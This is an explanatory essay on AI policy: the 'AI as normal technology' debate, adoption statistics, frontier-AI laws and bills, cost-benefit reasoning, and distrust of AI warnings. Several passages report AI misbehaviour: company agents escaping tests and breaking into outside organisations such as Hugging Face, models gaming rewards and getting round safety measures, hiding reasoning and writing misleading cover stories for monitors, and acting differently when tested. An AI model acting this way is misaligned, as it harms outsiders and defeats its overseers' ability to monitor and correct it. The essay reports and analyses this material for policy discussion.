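Narayanan and Kapoor say that alignment has made language models less harmful and was essential to selling them, but they doubt that it can be the main defence against misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a user advertising shoes from one trying to steal passwords. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can catch the attempted theft whether a person or a model wrote the email.

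In the Asterisk statement they went further and agreed with *AI 2027* that alignment remains unsolved. Both sides supported research into interpretability, into reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and into the Superalignment team's problem of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Both also wanted every AI system treated as possibly misaligned and kept away from critical systems such as nuclear weapons. The two sides differed over what to rely on if AI becomes superhuman. *AI 2027* predicts that every other form of control will fail by then, which would make alignment indispensable.

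### How fast AI is spreading

The essay's evidence on adoption dates from 2024. In August of that year, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The economists who estimated those hours put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equal to a quarter of the share of hours in which people used it.

Newer figures show wider but still shallow use. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit, a share that had stopped growing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found many more occasional users than daily ones. At the other extreme, Claude had written 80% of the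 code that Anthropic added to its software by May 2026, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

| Measure of use in 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI | About 25% | Census Bureau, in Fortune |
| Computing and publishing firms that use it | Over 60% | Census Bureau, in Fortune |
| US employees who use it at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup |
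| US employees who use it at work daily | 16% | Gallup |
| Companies reporting any effect on operating profit | 37% | McKinsey |
| New code at Anthropic written by Claude | 80% | Salvaggio |

These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy as a whole. Thompson found in May that economic growth was average and unemployment below 5%, and that even radiologists, who had seemed easy to replace, were gaining jobs and pay. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, told a meeting of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable", as he reports in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026). Still, the figures are weak evidence that diffusion will take decades, because ChatGPT is only four years old and electricity had hardly affected productivity after forty years.

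Young people have taken to AI much faster than businesses have. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had already warned against reading too much into such numbers. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after reasoning models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. They conclude that giving people a new ability is quick, but changing how people work takes much longer.

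### What the critics say

The longest reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and his *AI 2027* co-authors. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious institutions when the boldest users set the pace. Doctors began consulting ChatGPT on their own, without waiting for a hospital to install a sepsis tool, and one study found that 76% of them had used it for clinical decisions. The guide replies that surveys of doctors lump trivial uses together with serious ones. When the American Medical Association asked about particular uses, about 12% of doctors said they sought a chatbot's second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys measured different things. The Medical Association's is more informative about risky use, but it dates from 2024.

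The AI Futures Project's more serious objection is that AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have built it, because they face few regulations and their staff are expert users. In the earlier example, an ability took 6 months to invent and over 16 years to reach everybody. If it instead takes 1 month to reach the company's own researchers, inventing twice as fast cuts the total from 7 months to 4. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms then does not delay the development of more capable AI, though it may still delay the effects on everyone else. Alexander and his colleagues also name governments and armed forces as early users who matter more than the average firm. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about catastrophe.

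Narayanan replied to part of this in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI was doing. He pointed out that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code and release products moderately faster, but nobody has clearly shown that users are better off. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify in advance, including the decisions that connect one task with the next. His argument is a good reason not to infer an explosion from the share of code that AI writes. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic is harder for his argument to explain, though it is very uncertain.

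Critics also say that the essay assumes limits it should prove. It treats the two decades that self-driving cars needed as a sign of how slowly machines learn in the real world, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months. The AI Futures Project concludes that today's AI needs too much data, and sees no reason why future AI should need more than a person does. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect other limits, such as the time that drug trials take and people's unwillingness to let AI companies experiment on them. Their case is weaker on how much experience a machine will need, because one technical advance could remove that limit.

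*AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI cannot usefully be called more intelligent than people who work with AI. Any improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the people, so the claim is true by definition. For years a chess player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 the human had nothing left to add. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception because speed matters more there than in most work. But speed does not explain how AI overtook people at predicting the shapes of proteins. Human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy, and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

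The comparison with electricity may also assume what it is meant to prove, because electricity could not do the thinking that goes into new technology. If AI can, the slow spread of earlier technologies is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will replace people in much of what they do over the next few decades.

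In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant "mundane" or "predictable", and that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title. Their thesis, which they call "almost tautological", is that AI affects society only through a long chain of causes and that people can intervene at many points along it. This weaker claim is easy to accept, but it does not support their policy. Somebody could accept it and still want to restrict powerful models, since deciding who may have them is one of the points where people can intervene. The case against restrictions depends on the stronger claims that diffusion takes decades and that ordinary controls will hold.

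### What would change their minds

According to the guide, new breakthroughs would not undermine the thesis, because it is about how slowly AI's effects arrive and never depended on AI progress stalling. Its authors would abandon it if somebody built and deployed "strong AGI" within ten years of the joint statement. Asterisk defines this as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything faster and cheaper. That has not happened. The test also comes too late to be much use, because a government that waited for strong AGI would have no time left to prepare.

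Narayanan and Kapoor have named recursive self-improvement as an earlier warning sign, but their position on it has become more cautious. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, O'Reilly quoted Narayanan as saying that even self-improvement would not be "an exception to these patterns" of slow diffusion. In a footnote to the guide, they admitted that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrived. By July 2026, Narayanan was telling a conference in Seoul that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a break with the past, and gave self-improvement as an example (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He still thinks that obstacles outside the laboratory would prevent self-improvement from leading to superintelligence.

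Some recent evidence favours the critics. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916. They found that the "single prompt" behind it ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code. But they still accepted it as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no help. According to the joint statement, this was not expected before strong AGI.

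The results on open-ended research still favour the normal-technology view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will regularly test whether agents can do such research. In their first trial, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents wrote. In September, Anthropic's own chart still showed none of its work at the highest level of automation. Narayanan wrote that people could lose control if AI improved itself with nobody involved at any stage, and that such self-improvement would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

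## Whether rules for AI depend on its being powerful

Even if AI is weak, as the autocomplete argument against special regulation assumes, it may need rules if it is unreliable and many people depend on it. Some of the best-known critics of language models want rules for that reason. Governments regulate many products that have no intelligence, such as ladders, cots and electric plugs, because people get hurt when they fail.

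### Critics who want rules

In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in AI training. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, replied that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds distracted from harm that companies were already doing. They wanted laws to make it clear when people are looking at synthetic text or images, and to force developers to disclose their training data and the design of their models. They also wanted companies to be held accountable for what their products produce. None of this depends on a model being powerful, since a weak one can still repeat the prejudices in its training data or be used to flood a website with fake reviews.

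Gary Marcus went further when he testified to the US Senate two months later. He asked for a safety review before any wide release, similar to the trials for new medicines, and for an agency that could monitor products afterwards and recall them. Despite his low opinion of language models, he asked for stricter rules than any American state has since passed.

AI's limited ability alone does not make rules unnecessary. A sceptic can fairly reply that Bender and Marcus are largely asking for consumer protection, and that laws about catastrophe need separate evidence. The case for each law therefore depends on what that law requires.

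### What the laws and bills require

Most laws on frontier models apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, often 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). A chip that did a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, so these laws cover only companies that can run tens of thousands of chips together for weeks.

| Law or proposal | When it applies | Main duties |
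|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Safety plan, means of shutting the model down, outside audits, no release if the risk of mass harm is unreasonable |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety plan, reports on new models and on serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers |
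| EU AI Act, basic duties | Any general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open models | Technical documents, copyright policy, public summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" duties | Over 10²⁵ operations, or comparable abilities | Testing, reduction of risks, incident reports, security |
| FRONTIER Act (text of July 2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger spenders | Published safety plan, yearly audit, outside assessment of the biggest developers |
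| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Advanced models | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Government testers inside companies, binding safety standards, liability for what models do |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 because of its scope, not because he thought AI harmless. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. A year later he signed the milder SB 53. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, that law mainly requires each large developer to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, meaning outcomes that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating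 the Frontier* (2026), and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around published safety plans.

The European Union's AI Act is broader, because its basic duties apply to general-purpose models far below the frontier. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", but the developer can submit evidence that it doesn't, so a company that believed its product was only autocomplete could argue that. The European Commission can also place a smaller model in this category if its abilities are comparable.

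Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales for breaching these duties. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents as the first test of these powers. The Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials asked both companies in October whether the agents had broken into any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

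The investigations may fail because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Stanciuc's report mentions a theory that the companies could still have failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but lawyers dispute that the Act reaches that far, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so it could be argued that it does not cover a test that reached the real world by accident.

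Three main proposals were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, much as Marcus proposed in 2023. Hashim and colleagues think this requirement would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does, although the president has promised to rely on existing law.

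The SAFE AI Act is the strictest. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models may gain abilities and how far research may run without human oversight. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the act, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

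These duties rest on different assumptions about AI. A limit on how fast AI abilities may grow makes sense only if they could soon grow dangerously fast, so someone who accepts the autocomplete argument's premise about pace has good reason to oppose such a limit. That person has much less reason to oppose SB 53, because a company with a harmless model can write a short plan explaining why it is harmless.

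### Whether existing law is enough

Michael Lind and President Trump would rely on existing laws, and a Canadian case shows that such laws can cover a chatbot's mistakes. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal did not need an AI law to do this, and laws against fraud and discrimination also apply whatever tool the offender uses.

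Existing law has more trouble with harm that nobody intended. American computer crime law mainly punishes people who deliberately get into a system without permission, but nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. A victim can sue for negligence but has to show what a careful developer would have done, and there are few agreed standards for that. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk similarly includes acts by an unsupervised model that "would constitute murder, assault, extortion, or theft".

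Lawsuits also come after the damage. A company with $2 billion in assets cannot pay for a $50 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. Courts also seldom hear about near misses, which is why nearly every law in the table requires companies to report incidents. Someone who prefers existing law could still accept a short amendment on liability and a duty to report while rejecting a new regulator. Lind's position allows this, since he would modify old laws where necessary.

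### Uses or models

Many engineers and business groups argue that governments should regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. The same model can write a wedding speech, a diagnosis or a fraudulent email, and only some of these need rules. Electric drills, hospital pumps and lifts all contain motors, but we regulate them separately. Lind and Bender both hold that AI is not one technology, which leads to the same conclusion, though Bender wants more regulation than Lind does.

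This is a good argument about most everyday harm. A hospital knows far more than a model's developer about what a wrong diagnosis would do to its patients. But thousands of products may depend on one model, and the companies that build them usually can't inspect its training data or remove a dangerous ability. If each company has to test for the same flaw, they repeat the work, and none of them can fix the flaw in the model itself. A rule about uses would also not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because one of the models responsible was an unreleased prototype.

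Governments can regulate both how AI is used and the models themselves. The AI Act has separate rules for risky uses, such as screening job applicants, and for general-purpose models. The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, would have divided these responsibilities between levels of government. It would have barred states from adding their own audit, incident-reporting and disclosure rules for frontier models, but left them free to regulate how people deploy and use AI, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supported the bill.

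### Definitions that go out of date

A threshold written into a statute stays fixed while the technology changes. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing power to reach a given ability. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it, although it would be just as dangerous. A fixed threshold will also burden harmless products if most companies eventually train models above it and the frontier has moved far beyond them.

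Lawmakers can let an official adjust a law's thresholds, but they often limit that power. California removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the attorney general update one of the bill's definitions. The July text of the FRONTIER Act let a new regulator raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. It did not mention lowering them, so it protected companies if the rule became too broad but did little about small models that became dangerous.

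Legislators can also keep the technical detail out of the statute. AEI calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, because developers write their own safety plans and can update them. The weakness is that each company also chooses how demanding its plan is.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors prefer private inspectors, which the government would license and the biggest developers would have to hire. In answers about an earlier draft, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) called such firms "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, made the same case in a statement on Capitol Releases: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work."

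He is right about frozen rules, but a developer that hires its own inspector can choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that turned out to be nearly worthless. The FRONTIER Act's safeguard in July was a yearly report to Congress on whether the inspectors were independent of the AI industry, which would reveal a lack of independence but not prevent it.

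### The burden on small companies

Complying with regulation costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. A $2 million audit takes 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, and 20% for one that earns $10 million. A law meant to restrain the largest AI companies could therefore protect them from competitors, and some people suspect that this is why those companies ask for regulation.

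Lawmakers have mostly responded by exempting small companies. To avoid overburdening start-ups, a California Assembly committee limited SB 53's definition of a large developer to companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. By September 2025, the bill's supporters had made further concessions to its opponents by raising the threshold to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly (2025).

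The FRONTIER Act classified developers by both revenue and spending on AI, measured over three years. A "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI, and a "very large" one had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion. Only the very large ones would need a permanent outside inspector. A small new company would not meet either definition.

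Exemptions like these address most of the complaint but leave a gap, because a small company can download a powerful open model and remove its safeguards for far less than $1 billion. Large companies also have objections that exempting small ones won't address. Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice warned that an "aggressive auditing regime" and duties to share data could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act allows companies to black out trade secrets in what they publish, but its inspectors would see everything, so the secrets could still leak.

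### Mistakes that last

Early rules can also be wrong and hard to remove. In 1865 the British Parliament limited steam vehicles on country roads to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The flag was no longer compulsory after 1878, but the speed limit lasted until 1896. David Collingridge's dilemma is that people know least about a technology when it is easiest to control, which is a general reason to expect such errors.

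The Great American AI Act, a draft that later led to the FRONTIER Act, is a recent American example. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override a wide range of state AI laws. If Congress had passed it and then failed to improve it, the country could have had weaker protection than with no federal law.

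Congress has since corrected much of this at the drafting stage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, describes how the sponsors turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks. The July bill overrode fewer state laws than the draft, and the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. But a bill is much easier to change than a statute, so an expiry date is the better protection. Under the July text, an emergency order against a model would lapse after 45 or 90 days unless the government made a new finding, while the rest of the law would continue indefinitely.

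The effects of delay can also be hard to reverse once hospitals, banks and armies depend on systems that nobody was required to test. The danger of lasting mistakes is therefore a better reason to write rules that are easy to change than to have no rules.

### What has to be true for a rule to pay

All these disagreements fit into the usual comparison of a rule's cost with the probability and size of a disaster, once it also counts how much of the harm the rule prevents. Let H be the size of a possible harm, p the chance that it happens without the rule, e the share of it that the rule prevents, and C the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having if

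p × e × H > C, or equivalently p > C / (e × H)

In a hypothetical case, a harm would cost $1,000 billion, and a rule that costs $1 billion would prevent 20% of it. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the harm is above 1 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%.

| Change to the example | The rule pays if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| The harm is 100 | 5% |
| The rule prevents only 2% of the harm | 5% |
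| The rule costs 10 | 5% |
| The rule also causes harm of 5 | 3% |

Someone who thinks the chance of harm is 1% should support the rule in the first row and oppose it in all the others. Two people can therefore agree about how capable AI is and still disagree about a law.

People who argue about AI laws disagree about all of these numbers. Yann LeCun and Paul Christiano disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, and LeCun also thinks the worst realistic accident would be much smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions on powerful models would hold for long, which would mean the restrictions prevent only a small share of the harm. NetChoice disputes the cost. The autocomplete argument concerns only the chance and size of the harm, so even if it is right about both, it doesn't settle whether a cheap and effective rule is worth having.

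The same calculation can also justify rules for weak AI. Suppose the harm is only 10 but has a 90% chance of happening, as with a customer-service chatbot that regularly gives people wrong information about refunds. A rule that prevents 20% of that harm saves 1.8 on average, which is more than the rule's cost if it costs 1. Bender's case for regulation has this form, with modest harm that is almost certain.

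A rule that itself causes harm can reverse the result. Bullock's objection to overriding state laws and Hugging Face's trouble with the filters on commercial models both concern this kind of harm. In the table, the rule does a fixed amount of damage, which a high enough chance of catastrophe would outweigh. A rule that makes the catastrophe itself more likely is worse. If confining powerful models to a few companies cut the danger from criminals by 20% of the total danger but increased the danger from a single shared flaw by 25% of the total, the rule would do net harm however likely the catastrophe was, and a higher estimate of p would make the rule look worse.

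### Rules that wait for a test result

A conditional rule takes effect only if a model shows a particular ability. It must specify the test, the result that triggers the rule and what the developer must then do. For example, a law could say that if a supervised trial shows that a model significantly helps untrained people make a dangerous virus, its developer must protect the model from theft and may not release it until safeguards pass a further test. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), and several AI companies have voluntary policies of this kind.

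Conditional rules are awkward for anyone who believes the autocomplete argument, because a sceptic who is sure that text predictors will never be dangerous should expect to pay for a few tests and nothing else. Suppose the test costs 0.1 and the duties cost 10 if the model triggers them. Someone who puts the chance of that at one in a thousand expects the whole rule to cost 0.11, nearly all of it for the test. Someone who puts the chance at one in two expects it to cost 5.1 and thinks the money well spent.

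A consistent sceptic can still object to the tests. If a test wrongly flags a harmless model 2% of the time and developers submit 20 harmless models a year, there is about a 33% chance that at least one triggers the rule by mistake (1 − 0.98²⁰). Results can also depend heavily on the software around a model, as they did when GPT-6.2 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games. And a test of dangerous abilities can do damage if the agent escapes the test environment. These problems are reasons to repeat tests, allow appeals and isolate the computers properly. They would justify rejecting conditional rules altogether only if the test results were almost meaningless.

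People who distrust the government have a different objection, that officials may misuse a power once they have it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act shows how a law can limit this. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model only after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, though a preliminary finding would be enough for a provisional order. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. But the finding would depend on an official's judgement about danger, so it gives a distrustful sceptic less assurance than a rule tied to a fixed score on a published test.

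People who are more worried about AI also have reason to dislike conditional rules. A test can miss an ability that users later discover, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Bender is concerned about people whom present systems already harm, and conditional rules about weapons or escape do nothing to help them.

Timing is also difficult, because a conditional rule is useful only if the law is already in force when a model passes the test. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. Hashim and colleagues call that "a very, very long wait". Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can easily accept that delay, and has little reason to put off passing the law.

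## Distrust of the people who warn, and what the public believes

Many people dismiss warnings about AI because of who gives them. Some of the most prominent warnings come from companies that sell AI, and critics suspect these companies of using them to advertise their products, shut out competitors, or distract from harm they already do. People can suspect any of this without having an opinion on how language models work.

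### What a motive proves

A warning is testimony, and its value depends on whether the speaker would have given it anyway. By Bayes' rule, a listener should multiply the odds of danger by a ratio:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener initially thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is gravely dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19, and then hears one warning.

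| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits from warning and would do it anyway | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Profits a little | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Has almost nothing to gain | 80% | 10% | 30% |

A selfish motive can make a warning useless as evidence, as in the first row, but the estimate then stays at 5% rather than falling. A man who sells burglar alarms will warn of burglars whether or not there are any, so his warning is no reason to think burglars are either more or less likely.

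Several warnings together are also weaker evidence than they seem if the people giving them influenced one another. If ten researchers formed their views from the same few books, their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to ten.

### Warnings as advertising

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes a careful case that the warnings help to sell AI, whether or not anyone intends them to. He argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation.

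Serazio was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replies that a warning can also serve as advertising, and he accepts that the risks may be real. If his charge is true, it is a reason to give little weight to a company's own warnings and to doubt its claims about its models' abilities, though outsiders can sometimes check those claims. For example, dozens of people compiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis for themselves, and Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

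Yann LeCun, who thinks the warnings are wrong, told Forlini that when Dario Amodei and Sam Altman say AI could kill everyone, they frighten the public and hurt the industry. He called it "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He and Serazio could both be right, since a message that puts off the public might still impress investors. The companies seem to prefer a different message in their television commercials. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs.

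The advertising charge also cannot explain warnings from people with no AI product to sell. Swoboda and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly to criticise the company freely. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell made their careers in universities. Academics can have selfish motives too, such as fame or research money, but a professor can become famous as easily by dismissing the danger as by warning of it.

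The people who dismiss the warnings also have commercial interests. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, and Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, reports that Huang put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%. Huang said that the talk of doom made no sense to him, so the people behind it must have ulterior reasons, but he then said he did not know what their motives were. His reasoning assumes that the warnings are false, so it cannot show that they are. Huang accepted that concern about AI safety is legitimate, and he wants companies to put more engineering effort into safety.

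### Warnings as a weapon against competitors

LeCun's older complaint is about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules written in its own favour. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting it. Two years later, when an American senator was alarmed by an Anthropic report on hacking, LeCun told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. He thought they were using dubious studies to get openly available models regulated out of existence.

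In October 2026 LeCun described Amodei differently, telling Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and that followers of effective altruism inside AI companies suffered from "paranoia". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members have spent heavily on reducing AI risk. LeCun mentioned that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of the movement's largest funders. Amodei denies being an effective altruist.

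The two accusations are hard to reconcile, because a deluded person believes his own warning and someone who exaggerates a danger to hurt competitors does not. A sincere person can still profit from his beliefs, and a large company can employ both kinds of people. But if Amodei is sincere, LeCun can't answer him by exposing his motives and has to show that he is mistaken about AI.

If true, the charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to read a company's proposals with suspicion, but it does not show that there is no danger, or even that the proposals are bad. A seat belt manufacturer would profit from a law making seat belts compulsory, and the law would still save lives. Readers can test the charge by checking whom a bill burdens. Recent American bills exempt small developers from most duties, which makes them poor tools for holding back start-ups, but a rule that no openly available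 model could satisfy would help the companies that keep their models private.

Huang accuses the same companies of nearly the opposite, wanting to escape the laws that already apply to them. "They're actually not asking for more laws," he said, according to Hong. Companies could want both, by accepting a new law in exchange for protection from older ones. The text of each proposal is therefore better evidence of what they want than a general theory about AI companies.

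### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public.

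Its signatories include Dan Hendrycks, Nate Soares and Roman Yampolskiy, who all warn of extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible under the name Beff Jezos. Gary Marcus, Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Hendrycks as saying that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that confuses its own dominance with the greater good.

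They could all sign partly because of how the organisers worded the text. Its first sentence describes Anthropic's warnings without itself predicting that AI will escape human control. Critics with opposing views can also share the complaint about "self-serving regulation". Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, whereas accelerationists usually accuse it of wanting too much regulation.

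The list of names shows that people can distrust Anthropic's motives without holding any particular view of AI's dangers. Soares and Verdon both distrust the company, but Soares fears that AI will kill everyone and Verdon wants it sooner. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) objects to a gap between the company's "safety" image and its conduct, which matters most to people who think the danger is real. The number or fame of the signatories does not show that their charges are true, but some of the charges can be checked, including one that Anthropic dropped its promises to pause on its own when it changed its safety policy in February.

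### Fears inside the companies

Employees know more than outsiders about a company's unreleased models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that those models have been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

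Her sources described two technical problems. Training on rewards makes models better at gaming the tests they are trained on, including by getting round safety measures when this raises their score. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, and have sometimes written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

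This testimony is harder to dismiss as advertising than a chief executive's speech. Employees of AI companies usually own shares, and a delayed release or a halt to training could cost them a lot of money. These employees also said they feared that their own executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even when this is expensive.

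One reason for caution is that the sources are anonymous, so readers cannot judge how much each of them knows or whether they all heard the same rumours. A report that a company's secret models are too powerful to release also flatters the company. And one of the solutions Mills describes would suit the companies well, because they would keep the best models for themselves and sell products made with them, while competitors and outside researchers would have no access.

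Other evidence suggests that the fear is sincere. The Financial Times reported in September that staff at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. Forlini mentions this report alongside LeCun's remark that "apparently people are having mental issues". Distress is strong evidence that people believe what they say, which counts against the charge of advertising. It does very little to show that they are right, so LeCun's charge of delusion remains open.

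### Whether the warnings distract

The third charge comes mainly from people who think AI is already harmful. In June 2023, Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, described talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The same month, an editorial in the scientific journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An article in The Wire Science combines this charge with the autocomplete argument. It says there is no obvious path from models that predict the next word to a machine with hostile intentions. One reason it gives for why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" is that calling attention to a hypothetical threat costs companies much less than dealing with the harm they are causing now.

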